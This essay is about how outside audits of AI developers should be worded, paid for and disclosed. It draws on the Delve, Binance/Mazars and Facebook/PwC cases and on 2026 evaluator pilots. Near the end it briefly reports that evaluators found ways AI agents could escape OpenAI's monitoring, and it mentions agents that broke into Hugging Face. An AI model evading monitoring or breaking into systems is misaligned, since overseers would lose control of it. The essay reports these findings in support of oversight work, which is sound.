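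Delve denied the allegations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*, writing that it doesn't issue reports. It said it gives auditors access to the evidence and provides a draft for customers to edit, and that independent, licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. It also said that overlapping language is normal because many companies adopt the same standard set of controls, and that its ready-made minutes and policies are templates for customers to adapt.

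This is a reasonable explanation for identical lists of controls but a poor one for identical test results. Even if each company had only a 1 in 50 chance of a significant staff change during the period, the chance that none of the 259 had one would be about half a percent. However, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, described the leaked documents as drafts, and matching text in drafts doesn't prove that auditors skipped the tests before signing the final versions. It does suggest that somebody wrote down results before anyone had done the tests, which is bad practice even if an auditor later did them.

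The company's tone changed somewhat in a later post, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, in which Kaushik wrote that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". He said Delve was removing audit firms that didn't meet its standards and halting any automation that interacted with audit work. Delve also offered customers free repeat audits by independent auditors, and said customers would be able to see its communications with auditors. But Kaushik rejected the fraud allegations. He said an attacker had bought Delve's service under false pretences and stolen its data, and that the posts making the allegations mixed fabricated claims with screenshots taken out of context.

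Much less is established. The Tech reported that Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, had removed it from its directory, and that one of the founders described this as "parting ways". On its web page *System and Organization Controls*, the AICPA says it is looking into anonymous allegations about an unnamed compliance vendor and promises action against members if it finds that they broke professional standards. Bloomberg Law reported that a proposed class action over a data breach at the recruiting company Mercor names Delve as a defendant. ComplianceHub (2026), writing soon after the first suits, noted that the allegations were unproven and that no defendant had been found liable. There doesn't appear to be a public ruling yet on whether the auditors did their tests.

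Scape, one of Delve's customers, maintains in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its security controls exist and operate independently of Delve, and that the question is whether anyone properly verified them. That may well be true. A company can have good controls and a worthless report about them, but its customers can't learn from that report that the controls are good.

Each of Delve's customers would normally have seen only its own report, and the pattern became obvious when someone compared hundreds. Terry O'Brien of Schellman had already told Journal of Accountancy that some high-volume firms' reports were identical apart from the client's logo. Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, so if they publish their reports, anyone can compare them across companies and years. Readers should look for details that would be hard to reuse, such as the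 number of alerts, the names of the systems and the reasons for specific failures. They should also be curious about a long report with no exceptions. Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* gives similar advice about "zero incidents" across many organisations.

### How long the findings stay useful

If a reviewer accurately reports that staff reviewed all 18,000 alerts on time in 2026, the finding will remain true, but it will become weaker evidence of the company's current conduct with every change the company makes. Most readers want to know about current conduct. METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* contains a standard warning that controls may become inadequate as conditions change and that people may follow the procedures less well than before.

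*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts audit findings into three levels, which go out of date at different speeds. Findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, because people find new ways to get past its safeguards and developers change the model. Findings about the surrounding systems, such as access controls and logging, last longer, and findings about governance, such as who can stop a release, last longest. The paper is about a company's own internal auditors, but an outside reviewer's findings would go out of date in the same way.

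A new model can make some findings irrelevant while barely affecting others. The old model's score on a dangerous-capability test doesn't carry over to the new one. Findings about alerts might still apply if the same people use the same monitoring software. But if the new model sets off 250 alerts a day instead of 50, the on-call team may no longer keep up, and the reviewer would have to look at the design again.

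A change to the control in the middle of the year also weakens the sample. Suppose the company replaces its monitoring software on 1 July, and the reviewer's 60 random alerts include 30 from each half of the year. The reviewer has tested two controls with 30 cases each. If neither sample contains a failure, the upper limit on each control's failure rate is 9.5%, not 4.9%. The report should give the results for each half separately, since the second half's results matter most to a reader interested in the current control.

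An annual review covers a long period, including holidays and staff changes, and suits governance rules that rarely change, but it is too slow for the models themselves. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual reports.

Quarterly checks catch a broken control sooner, but they take more staff time, and the reviewer mustn't make up for that by shrinking the samples. If a yearly sample of 60 were divided into four samples of 15, a quarter with no failures in its sample would have an upper limit of about 18% on its failure rate. The four samples together would still support a claim about the whole year, but each would be weak evidence about its own quarter.

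Continuous checking uses software to test each case as it happens. It works well for deadlines, access lists and settings, where the right answer doesn't depend on judgement. For example, the software can send a second message if nobody has opened an alert after 20 hours, which may prevent an exception instead of just recording it. The software and the data it receives also need testing. DeepDelver alleges that many of Delve's supposed automatic connections to customers' systems were just places to upload screenshots, while Delve says it supports more than 120 automated integrations. A reviewer could settle that sort of dispute by changing a harmless setting and checking whether the monitoring software detects the change.

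Brundage and colleagues recommend combining these approaches, with periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance, automated monitoring of things that change quickly, and an extra review after a major release or serious incident. A company that signed the White House accord could sensibly have its internal team run the continuous checks, and have the outside reviewer test those checks every quarter and do the full set of procedures once a year. The extra review matters most, because without it a company could release a much more capable model the day after its annual report and keep advertising the report for another year.

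Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and want auditors to list the conditions under which it holds. In the example of the alerts, the reviewer could write that the findings cover decisions made between 1 January and 31 December 2026 with the monitoring software then in use, but not any model the company released later. If the company replaces the software the following February, it should mark those findings as out of date wherever it has published them.

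## Wording the report so that it is not taken for approval

Even if a reviewer tests every alert and reports every exception, readers may still believe that an outsider has approved the company's models. Accountants had this problem in 2022 with a report on a cryptocurrency exchange, and a related problem a few years earlier with a report on Facebook's privacy controls. Enough of the wording in both cases is public to compare what the accountants wrote with how their clients and the press interpreted it.

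### Binance's bitcoin

When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, at least $8 billion of its customers' money was missing. Customers of other exchanges wanted to know whether their money was still there. Binance, the largest exchange, hired the South African branch of the accounting firm Mazars to check its bitcoin. Mazars did the work as agreed-upon procedures under ISRS 4400, so it was supposed to report findings without a conclusion.

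Mazars' *Proof of Reserve ("POR") Report* (2022), dated 7 December, covers only bitcoin and two tokens that represent it, as they stood one second before midnight on 22 November. It doesn't cover the other coins Binance held for customers, or what happened to the bitcoin afterwards. On the first page, Mazars printed the disclaimer that ISRS 4400 requires, including the statement that it gave no opinion.

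The disclaimer was easy to find, but Mazars weakened it elsewhere:

- The title contains the word "proof", though ISRS 4400 requires a title that clearly indicates an agreed-upon procedures report.
- The opening sentence gives the purpose as offering customers "additional transparency and reassurance". Further down, Mazars declines to give assurance. An accountant knows the difference between the two words, but few customers would.
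- Mazars wrote that it "ensured" that Binance's database query was designed to produce a complete and accurate list of what it owed customers, though it relied on management's explanation of the query. IAASB warns reviewers against that wording.
- To establish that Binance controlled its wallets, Mazars listed three methods and used "one or more" of them, without specifying which it used on which wallet. For some wallets, it checked only that public websites had labelled them as Binance's. A footnote explains that the websites add these labels on request, after a review that doesn't cover who holds the keys.

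The main result also needed careful reading. Binance held 582,486 bitcoin and owed its customers 597,602, so it could cover 97% of what it owed. But customers had themselves borrowed 21,860 bitcoin from Binance. Subtracting those loans gives the more flattering figure:

582,486 ÷ (597,602 − 21,860) = 101%

This is a sensible way to count if the borrowers had put up enough other cryptocurrency as security, but those other coins were mostly out of scope. In the last step, Mazars obtained a list from management to ensure that the security was worth more than the loans. The finding for that step records that Mazars obtained the list, but includes neither total, nor whether the security was worth more.

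Very little of this reached the public. Blockworks' *Binance Shows ‘Proof’ It Has All Your Bitcoin* records that Binance's chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, tweeted "Audited proof of reserves". The Block's *Binance's bitcoin reserves are collateralized 101% according to Mazars report* (2022) put the higher figure in its headline and said that a "global auditor" had "concluded" that the reserves were fully collateralized. Two months later, Fortune's *Binance says full audit of balance sheet to be delayed* (2023) still called the report an audit.

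Blockworks erred in the other direction, overstating the shortfall by about 45%. It treated 575,742 bitcoin as the amount Binance held, when that was the amount Binance owed after subtracting the loans. If a specialist news site can misread a four-page report this badly, the fault is at least partly in the report.

Some readers did notice the disclaimer. John Reed Stark, who once ran internet enforcement at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), pointed out that Mazars hadn't given an opinion or vouched for the numbers. According to Fortune, an accounting professor called the report "worthless". That was too harsh, since Mazars had read the balances from the public blockchains itself instead of taking Binance's word for them.

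On 16 December, nine days after the date on the report, Mazars stopped doing this work for all its cryptocurrency clients. The firm's explanation was that the public didn't understand how limited the reports were (NPR, 2022). Customers had withdrawn $6 billion from Binance between Monday and Wednesday of that week, but this followed the arrest of FTX's founder and news of government scrutiny of Binance, so the withdrawals don't measure the wording's effect.

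Mazars had also taken the report off its website by then, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Auditing firm cuts ties with crypto clients*. This probably made the report harder to understand, because it removed the disclaimer but not the word "audited", which was in a tweet that Mazars didn't control. A reviewer in that position should leave the report up and put a correction at the top.

PCAOB's *Exercise Caution With Third-Party Verification/Proof of Reserve Reports* (2023), a warning from its investor protection staff, tells investors that proof of reserve reports are not audits. It says they give no meaningful assurance, even if they claim to provide limited or reasonable assurance, because no uniform standard governs the work. An exchange's managers decide whether to publish the results, how much of them, and in what format. The exchange could also borrow assets for the day of the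 check and return them afterwards, just as an AI developer could put extra engineers on call during the week the reviewer visits.

### Facebook's privacy controls

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, accused Facebook in 2011 of deceiving users about their privacy. The resulting order, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outsider assess it every two years. Facebook hired PwC to do the assessments.

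In its *Report of Independent Accountants* (publicly released in 2018), PwC gave an opinion based on an examination, so this is not a findings-only report. According to CBS News, PwC essentially told the FTC that Facebook had an effective privacy programme. PwC wrote that the controls were operating with "sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information.

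The dates explain why the report later looked so bad:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 February 2015 | The period that PwC assessed begins |
| December 2015 | Facebook's executives learn that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, has misappropriated users' data |
| 11 February 2017 | The period ends |
| 12 April 2017 | PwC dates its report |
| March 2018 | News reports reveal the scale of the misuse, and the FTC opens an investigation |
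| July 2019 | The FTC announces a $5 billion settlement with Facebook |

So Facebook's leaders knew about the misuse for more than a year of the period in which PwC found the controls effective. CBS News couldn't tell from the redacted report whether anyone had told PwC. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, opposed the settlement as too lenient and noted that Facebook's "serious failures" happened while PwC was evaluating the company. For example, users could restrict information to their friends, but outside developers could still collect it.

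PwC did give an opinion that the controls worked, so a reader who felt reassured had understood it correctly and hadn't missed a disclaimer. The FTC's chairman, Joe Simons, blamed the quality of the work, which careful wording can't fix. He wrote to a senator that the agency had "effectively removed assessors, in this case and others" by not approving them again when they had been "insufficiently rigorous". His letter didn't name the firm, but Communications Daily's *FTC Removed Facebook’s Pre-Cambridge Analytica Privacy Auditor* (2019) identified it as PwC from earlier documents.

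Still, the wording made the opinion seem broader than it was. PwC judged the programme by "Company-specific criteria", much as a reviewer of an AI developer would use the developer's own framework. In a letter to the FTC about the previous assessment, Facebook (2015) described the criteria as nine assertions with 61 supporting controls. "Effective" therefore meant that Facebook's controls served the purposes Facebook itself had described.

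Even the FTC, which had ordered the assessments, had trouble working out what they covered, and an ordinary reader would have more. The FTC wrote to Facebook in June 2015 and again in June 2017 to ask how far PwC had looked at the companies Facebook had bought. After the 2015 letter, PwC explained that the assessment left out affiliates still operating independently, except where they used Facebook's controls.

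In its 2017 reply, Facebook also simplified the result. It wrote that PwC had concluded that Facebook's controls "were effective to protect the privacy" of users' information, leaving out "sufficient" and "reasonable assurance". The text just before the quoted sentence is redacted, so Facebook may have included a qualification there.

A reviewer who gives an opinion on an AI developer's controls should ask the company in writing to list every serious incident in the period, and should include the question and the answer in the report. The reviewer might write, "We asked for all cases in which a model reached a system outside its test environment. The company told us about four." A truthful answer from Facebook to such a question would have brought Cambridge Analytica into PwC's report, and a false answer would at least have been on record when the facts came out.

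### The title and the first page

Many people will see only the title, in a link or a search result, so it should give the kind of work, the subject and the dates, for instance "Agreed-upon procedures report on alert reviews and release approvals, January to June 2026". A title such as "Independent AI Safety Audit" would mislead most readers. The word "safety" is hard to avoid because many developers use it in the names of their frameworks, but the title can still make clear that the reviewer checked whether staff followed the framework.

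"Agreed-upon procedures" won't mean much to the public either. An accountant has to use the term under ISRS 4400, so the explanation should come straight after it. The first page for an invented developer might begin like this:

> We checked whether staff followed 30 of the 40 commitments in the company's safety framework. We did not test any AI model, and we do not know whether the company's models are safe. A model can be dangerous even if staff followed every rule we checked.
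>
> We found exceptions to four of the 30 commitments. They are listed below, before the other results.
>
> We did not examine:
>
> - whether the tests for help with biological weapons are any good
> - whether the danger thresholds in the framework are low enough
> - models that only the company's own staff use
> - anything that happened after 30 June 2026

The sentence explaining how a company could follow its rules and still release a dangerous model is probably the most useful one on the page. It is harder to dismiss than "We do not express an opinion or an assurance conclusion," which is accurate but which a reader could take for legal caution by someone who privately thinks everything is fine.

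The list of unexamined subjects needs to be specific for a similar reason. Professional reports often contain a paragraph on "inherent limitations" that could go into any report, and experienced readers skip it. A list that names subjects such as biological weapons and internal models will differ from one developer to the next, so even an expert can learn something from it. The reviewer should list the subjects that a worried reader would assume someone had checked.

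A developer's lawyers may object to "we do not know whether the company's models are safe" because it sounds alarming on a first page. But the sentence is true, and a developer that can't accept it was probably hoping that readers would take the report for approval. The reviewer should agree on the wording of the first page with the developer before starting the tests, when neither side knows the results and the reviewer can still turn the job down.

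The word "findings" can also mislead, because the findings of a public inquiry are closer to a verdict. The IAASB allows reviewers to write "factual findings" if they are concerned that readers will misunderstand. "What we found" would work equally well in a report for the public.

### A weak and a strong version of the same result

Most reviewers will put a summary at the front. The IAASB's standard requires such a summary to be objective and clear, and to come with a statement that reading it is no substitute for reading the whole report. The standard leaves the order of the results to the reviewer. If 26 of 30 commitments had no exceptions, the summary should start with the four that did, because many readers who see the 26 first will take it as a good exam mark and stop reading.

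The PCAOB's *Agreed-Upon Procedures Engagements* gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable ways to report the same result. In one, an accountant compares the number of street blocks paved in a year with the number in a chart. The accountant has to give the difference and may not write that one number "approximated" the other. In another, the accountant compares classification codes in two sets of documents and has to list every code that didn't match, rather than write that the codes "appeared to comply".

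The invented developer with the 24-hour alert promise makes a good test of these rules. Its reviewer checked 412 high-severity alerts and found three more that staff had deleted. Suppose that the 17 decisions by people with no record of opening the activity log were all among the 406 that staff made on time. Here are two ways to report this:

| Line | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
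| Heading | Human review of safety alerts: PASSED | Exceptions in the review of high-severity alerts |
| Result | We verified that staff promptly reviewed over 98% of alerts. | For 26 of 415 alerts, we found no record that a person opened the activity log and then recorded a decision within 24 hours. |
| Exceptions | We noted a small number of minor exceptions. | Four decisions took between 25 and 63 hours. Two alerts had no decision. Staff deleted three others with no recorded decision; management told us they were duplicates. The other 17 had a decision within 24 hours, but no record that the person had opened the activity log first. |
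| Coverage | Our procedures covered the company's alert population. | We checked every high-severity alert that the monitoring system or the messaging system recorded from 1 January to 30 June 2026. |
| Remedy | Management has taken appropriate corrective action. | Management told us that since 15 July the software has stopped staff from deleting an alert without a decision. We have not tested this. |
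| Limits | Our work is subject to inherent limitations. | We did not assess whether the decisions were right, whether 24 hours is soon enough, or whether the software misses dangerous behaviour. |
| Last line | Nothing came to our attention to suggest that the company does not manage alerts effectively. | (There isn't one.) |

The weak heading includes a grade, which is a judgement, and its phrase "safety alerts" sounds more like a verdict on safety than "high-severity alerts" does. A newspaper editor could print the weak heading unchanged.

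The two main results use the same records. The weak version's 98% is 406 divided by 412, which leaves out the three deleted alerts and counts the 17 decisions by people who may never have looked at the evidence. Under the definition of a review that the company and reviewer agreed beforehand, staff properly handled 389 of 415 alerts, or 94%. The reviewer could defend the 98%, but it is based on a looser standard. The weak version also uses "promptly" instead of stating the 24-hour limit, which makes this worse because the word praises the staff's speed without specifying it.

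In the line on exceptions, "minor" is the reviewer's own opinion, which readers cannot check. The strong version describes all 26 cases in four short sentences. A specialist could conclude from them that the late decisions are forgivable but the 17 unread logs are not, or the reverse.

"Alert population" sounds like a complete set, and a reader can't tell that there were two systems or that one held alerts that the other lacked. Calling the remedy "appropriate" endorses something the reviewer never tested. The last line of the weak version gives the reassurance that the PCAOB forbids in findings-only work. It also widens the subject from one deadline to alert management in general.

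The strong version could also mislead. A hostile reader might quote "26 exceptions" and leave out that staff handled most alerts as promised, so the number of exceptions and the number of alerts tested belong in the same sentence. A report also fails if readers wrongly take it for a condemnation, as Blockworks' error about Binance shows. A developer that expects this will be less willing to publish.

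A reviewer who gives an opinion on compliance would add that opinion to the strong version, for instance that the company broke its 24-hour promise often enough to matter. The exceptions should still come first, because the opinion is based on them.

### Seals, scores and words to avoid

People can copy a seal without the report, and a seal has no room for the dates, the exceptions or the list of what nobody examined. A developer could put one on the page for a model built after the review, and most visitors would think someone had tested that model. A reviewer that doesn't want to appear to approve a model shouldn't supply a seal or let the developer use its logo in advertising.

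A single score is nearly as bad. To produce one, someone has to decide how much a late form, an unread activity log and a missed report to the board each count toward the total. People will compare scores between companies, even though each company wrote its own rules. If the reviewer grades each commitment, the grades belong in the table beside the commitments and their exceptions, with no total.

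"Certified" and "verified safe" are obvious terms to leave out. The IAASB also warns against "present fairly" and "true and fair", which accountants use for opinions on financial statements, and against the vague claim to have performed such procedures "as we considered necessary". For AI, newer words such as "robust", "trustworthy", "aligned" and "cleared" are also a concern, because none of them describes the result of a step.

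The reviewer would avoid most misreadings by never calling a model or company "safe", except to state that it doesn't know whether the model or company is safe. Given what happened with Facebook, the reviewer should also call a control "effective" only when it names the job that the control does, as in "effective at getting alerts to a person within 24 hours".

### The developer's own summaries

Even if a reviewer follows all of these rules, the client can undo their effect in a press release. Facebook's next assessment is a good example because it was a tougher report. Under the new FTC order, the consulting firm Protiviti examined the first six months of Facebook's rebuilt privacy programme and wrote more than 230 pages. *Facebook's 'comprehensive' privacy improvements after US FTC order had 'gaps and weaknesses'* (Swift, 2021) quotes the report's executive summary, which the news service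 MLex obtained through a public records request. Facebook described the report to the FTC in a cover letter (Facebook, 2021) and to the public in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, written by its chief privacy officer (Protti, 2021).

| Protiviti's report | Facebook's letter to the FTC | Facebook's public post |
|---|---|---|
| The foundations are in place, "although their maturity and completeness vary" | Quotes the words about the foundations and stops before "although" | The foundations are in place "even if some are still developing" |
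| "substantial additional work is required" | "additional work is necessary" | There are "key areas where we can improve" |
| "gaps and weaknesses" | Repeats the phrase, on the fourth page | Lists them under "Opportunities for Improvement" |

None of these paraphrases is false, but each is slightly more favorable than the original, and together they make a mixed report sound like a good one. In the readable parts of the letter, "substantial" describes Facebook's investments and effort, not the work still to do. The post also puts progress before the gaps, which is the usual order for a company but can mislead a reader in a hurry.

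IAASB's rule on summaries covers only a summary that the reviewer puts in the report, so the contract needs rules for the client's own summary. After the Binance episode, the SEC chief accountant's *The Potential Pitfalls of Purported Crypto “Assurance” Work* recommended that accounting firms consider contractual limits on how a client describes non-audit work, including on misleading uses of the word "audit". If a client misleads the public anyway, the firm should consider a "noisy withdrawal", which means leaving and publicly dissociating itself from the client. Investors may otherwise assume that a silent firm agrees with the client's marketing.

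For an AI developer, the rules would differ slightly from one kind of document to another.

**Press releases and posts.** Hardly any company will choose the headline "Reviewer finds 26 lapses", so a fair compromise is a neutral one, such as "We have published an outside review of our safety procedures", provided the first paragraph includes the main exceptions and the fact that nobody tested the models. The rules should also cover executives' personal accounts, since Zhao misdescribed agreed-upon procedures as an audit in only four words. Another SEC bulletin warns investors about companies that boast of "successful" audits. A findings-only report has no pass or fail result, so a developer shouldn't announce that it passed one.

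**System cards.** A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its tests and risks. If the card mentions a procedural report, readers may assume the report is about the model, because everything else in the document is. If the model comes out in October and the report covers January to June, the card should state: "An outside firm checked our alert reviews from January to June. It did not examine this model or the tests described here." If a separate evaluator did test the model, the card should describe the two pieces of work in different paragraphs. Otherwise a reader may think that a single audit had both the accountant's independence and the evaluator's expertise.

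Large customers often send suppliers a questionnaire, which might include the yes-or-no question "Has an independent party audited your AI for safety?" For a company that has only a procedural report, the answer is no. A salesperson will be tempted to tick yes, attach the report and leave the customer to work out what it covers. The company should give its sales staff an approved answer, such as "No. An outside firm has checked whether we follow our safety procedures. Its report is attached."

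Many people will also learn what the report says from a chatbot. Before publication, the company and the reviewer could ask several AI systems to summarise it in three sentences and check whether the summaries mention its limits. If they don't, the report probably states the limits too far from the results. The developer should also check how its own chatbot replies when a customer asks whether an outsider has judged it safe.

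Wherever it mentions the report, the developer should link to the full text, keep qualifying clauses when it quotes, and avoid any adjective that the reviewer didn't use. The reviewer should see each summary before it goes out and have the right to object. That takes staff time, and a busy marketing department will forget, so the contract also needs a deadline for corrections, perhaps two working days. After that, the reviewer should be free to publish its own correction.

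### Does anybody read disclaimers?

A sceptic could reply that careful wording is a waste of effort. Mazars put its disclaimer on the first page, and the client and much of the press still called the report an audit. Most people who hear about a developer's report will never open it, and some who do will look for the result and skip the rest. On this view, a disclaimer mostly protects the reviewer. It might even do harm, because it lets an accounting firm lend its name to a claim while denying that it has.

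Much of this is true, but the disclaimer still had some use. Stark could contradict Zhao's tweet because Mazars had written down that it gave no opinion. Journalists, rival companies and professors read reports on behalf of people who don't, and they need a sentence they can quote. But such corrections take time and don't reach everyone, as Fortune's article two months later shows.

The objection is much stronger against a disclaimer that is separate from the result. A journalist can quote "101% collateralized" and leave out a disclaimer on the first page without noticing. The limit is harder to omit by accident when it is in the same sentence as the result, as in "Staff followed 26 of the 30 rules we checked, but we did not test whether the models are safe". A marketing department could still cut that sentence at the comma, but it would have to do so on purpose, and anyone could compare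 the quote with the original.

An experiment could measure how much a particular wording helps. The Binance and Facebook cases can't show this, because no similar group of customers was given a better report at the same time. Experiments with financial reports would help in choosing between drafts, but the results might not carry over to AI. Bank customers have a fair idea of what it means for their money to be missing, whereas people mean very different things when they call an AI model safe.

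A developer or reviewer could run its own test in a week. Recruit 300 people with no connection to the field and divide them at random into three groups of 100. One group reads the weak version of the summary, another reads the strong version, and the rest read only a short description of the company. Those who read a summary then answer three questions:

1. Did the reviewer conclude that the company's models are safe?
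2. Did the reviewer test any of the models?
3. Did staff break any of the rules that the reviewer checked?

Suppose that 40% of the people who read the weak version wrongly answer yes to the question about safety, against 20% of those who read the strong one. With *n* people in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ is roughly:

1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / *n*]

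For groups of 100, the margin is 12 percentage points, so the true improvement is probably between 8 and 32 points. With only 20 people in each group, the margin would be 28 points, and the same result could easily be luck.

The third group is there because people can answer all three questions correctly and still be too reassured. Everyone should therefore also rate, from 0 to 100, how likely the company's models are to be safe. If those who read no report give an average of 50 and those who read the strong version give 54, there is little to worry about, since a company that keeps its promises may well be slightly safer than one that doesn't. If those who read the strong version give 75 instead, the disclaimer has failed, even if all of them can repeat it.

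The same test would work for the press release, which matters more because more people will read it. The reviewer should write or at least approve the questions, and publish the results with the report. Even if only one in five readers got the main point wrong, it would be sensible to rewrite the first page and test it on new readers.

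## Disclosing who paid, what was seen and what was removed

An honest first page can still mislead readers, because the company may have picked a friendly reviewer, held back some records and cut the worst exception from the published copy. Readers also need to know who chose the reviewer, who paid, what other business the reviewer does with the company, what access the reviewer did and didn't get, who could change the text, and what they removed.

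AI developers settled at least some of these points with several outside evaluators in 2026. Most of those evaluators test models or monitoring systems and don't check compliance with a safety framework, so their terms are only a guide to what a compliance reviewer might get. But both kinds of reviewer face much the same problems with money, access and editing.

### Who chose the reviewer and who paid

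So far, developers have chosen their own evaluators. Accountants have rules about independence, but the White House accord has none. Desai, whose firm sells such reviews, objects that the accord doesn't specify how to handle conflicts of interest, such as when a firm assesses controls it helped to design. She wants assessors to disclose relevant commercial relationships before they start work, document how they manage conflicts, and accept independent checks on quality. Disclosure needn't be difficult. Fortune disclosed Schellman's interest in a one-sentence note above her article.

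In mid-September, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture announced that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, would be Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, which means it will work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. According to AFP, the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, citing the urgency of the work, but says the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Under a separate business relationship, Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR found that the press releases did not address the potential conflict of interest.

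A harsh report from Faculty could make those tools harder to sell. That isn't evidence that Faculty would soften a report, but a reader who learns about the other business from a journalist will wonder what else the companies left out.

On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, no frontier AI company should own or govern an evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with such companies, and no payment or reward should depend on what it finds. According to Reuters, the letter also calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. By October it had more than 200 signatures.

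Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business, unless its work promoting Anthropic's tools is too small to count as significant. It may well meet the condition on payment, since nothing in the announcement suggests that its fee depends on its findings. But that condition is easy to meet, and a firm that hopes to renew a large contract has a reason to please the client even if the fee is fixed. The French technology site Clubic also points out that Anthropic requires evaluators not to depend on it financially, yet Anthropic itself pays Accenture.

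METR avoids that problem by relying mostly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. METR's *Updates* reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. But METR still depends on the companies for access to unreleased models, and it uses a lot of free computing from them. It has disclosed that these benefits give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. It has also disclosed that it works from a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its projects have close personal relationships with AI company staff. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

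It would be hard to ban all such ties. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British firm that assesses the safety of complex systems, told NPR that people with enough expertise have probably crossed paths with the companies during their careers. That is a fair defence for an organisation that studies whether models might sabotage their developers, but a poor one for a firm that compares dates on approval forms, because many accountants have no ties to AI companies.

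Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, and uses Enron as a warning about auditors who depend on their clients. A fund would help by ending direct payment, but reviewers would still compete to be picked if each developer chose its own. Someone other than the developer would also have to choose the reviewer.

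### The dispute over who controls the text

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Reuters then reported, citing two unnamed people, that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in its talks with some evaluators appeared to have changed.

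Both companies disputed parts of this. Anthropic said that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that its previous evaluators control their own methods, criteria, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

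Anthropic's answer confirms that it wants the right to approve what some evaluators publish. If it treated compliance reviewers the same way, an accounting firm that did Anthropic's first yearly review would need permission to publish. OpenAI's answer rules out less than it seems to, because a company can control a report without approving the full text. Reuters saw a contract between an AI developer and an evaluator that bars the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If "confidential" covers everything that isn't already public, the developer can block almost any new fact in the report.

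### METR's pilot with four companies

METR has been unusually open about how its relations with AI companies affect what it writes. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and a good deal of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then approved the non-public facts that METR could disclose. METR wrote the public report itself, and the companies had no right to approve it, though they saw a draft a week before publication and METR made minor edits in response.

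METR states near the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. It explains further down that it noted a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. The statement doesn't count a number of interesting details that the companies also removed and that supported METR's main claims, so a reader could easily take it to mean that the companies removed very little.

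METR also gave each company the option to leave the pilot silently, for any reason, at any point before approving its private information for the report. It writes that its need for good working relationships influenced that offer and made it slow to push back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

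Leaving out a weak claim is normally good practice. But METR says these claims were unflattering, and readers can't tell whether a flattering claim with the same weaknesses would have stayed in.

The silent exit would be worse in a compliance review. Suppose ten developers each hire a reviewer, and three withdraw after seeing an unfavorable draft. The public would get seven fairly favorable reports and might conclude that the industry keeps its promises. METR may have needed to offer the option to get four competitors into an untested process, and four imperfectly disclosed assessments are probably better than none. A developer that has publicly promised a yearly review needs the option much less. It can announce the reviewer's name and the report's due date when it signs the contract, so that people will notice if no report appears.

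### OpenAI's pilot and its later agreements

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to test how well the company monitors its own AI agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and the devices OpenAI gave them never left the premises. They found several ways agents could have escaped OpenAI's monitoring or security limits.

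OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. They also agreed to let OpenAI redact sensitive information from the summary, and they could not independently disclose what it had redacted. These terms were stricter than the practice OpenAI described to Reuters in October, but the researchers had done the work earlier, that summer. Readers of the summary cannot tell whether the full report contains something worse.

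OpenAI told the researchers that it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards. The researchers published that statement and added that they hadn't verified it. The statement might not cover a flaw in a system used only inside the company, because it refers only to "production safeguards".

OpenAI had also influenced an earlier report by the same two organisations, about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. It redacted non-public information, and Reuters reported that METR and Redwood changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

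A reviewer should also report what it asked for, when the material arrived and what never came. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, which grew to six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had stopped after two days, they could have written that OpenAI gave them transcripts, and few readers would have asked how many were missing.

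In November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that they will get access to unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task. OpenAI says this supports its commitments under the White House accord.

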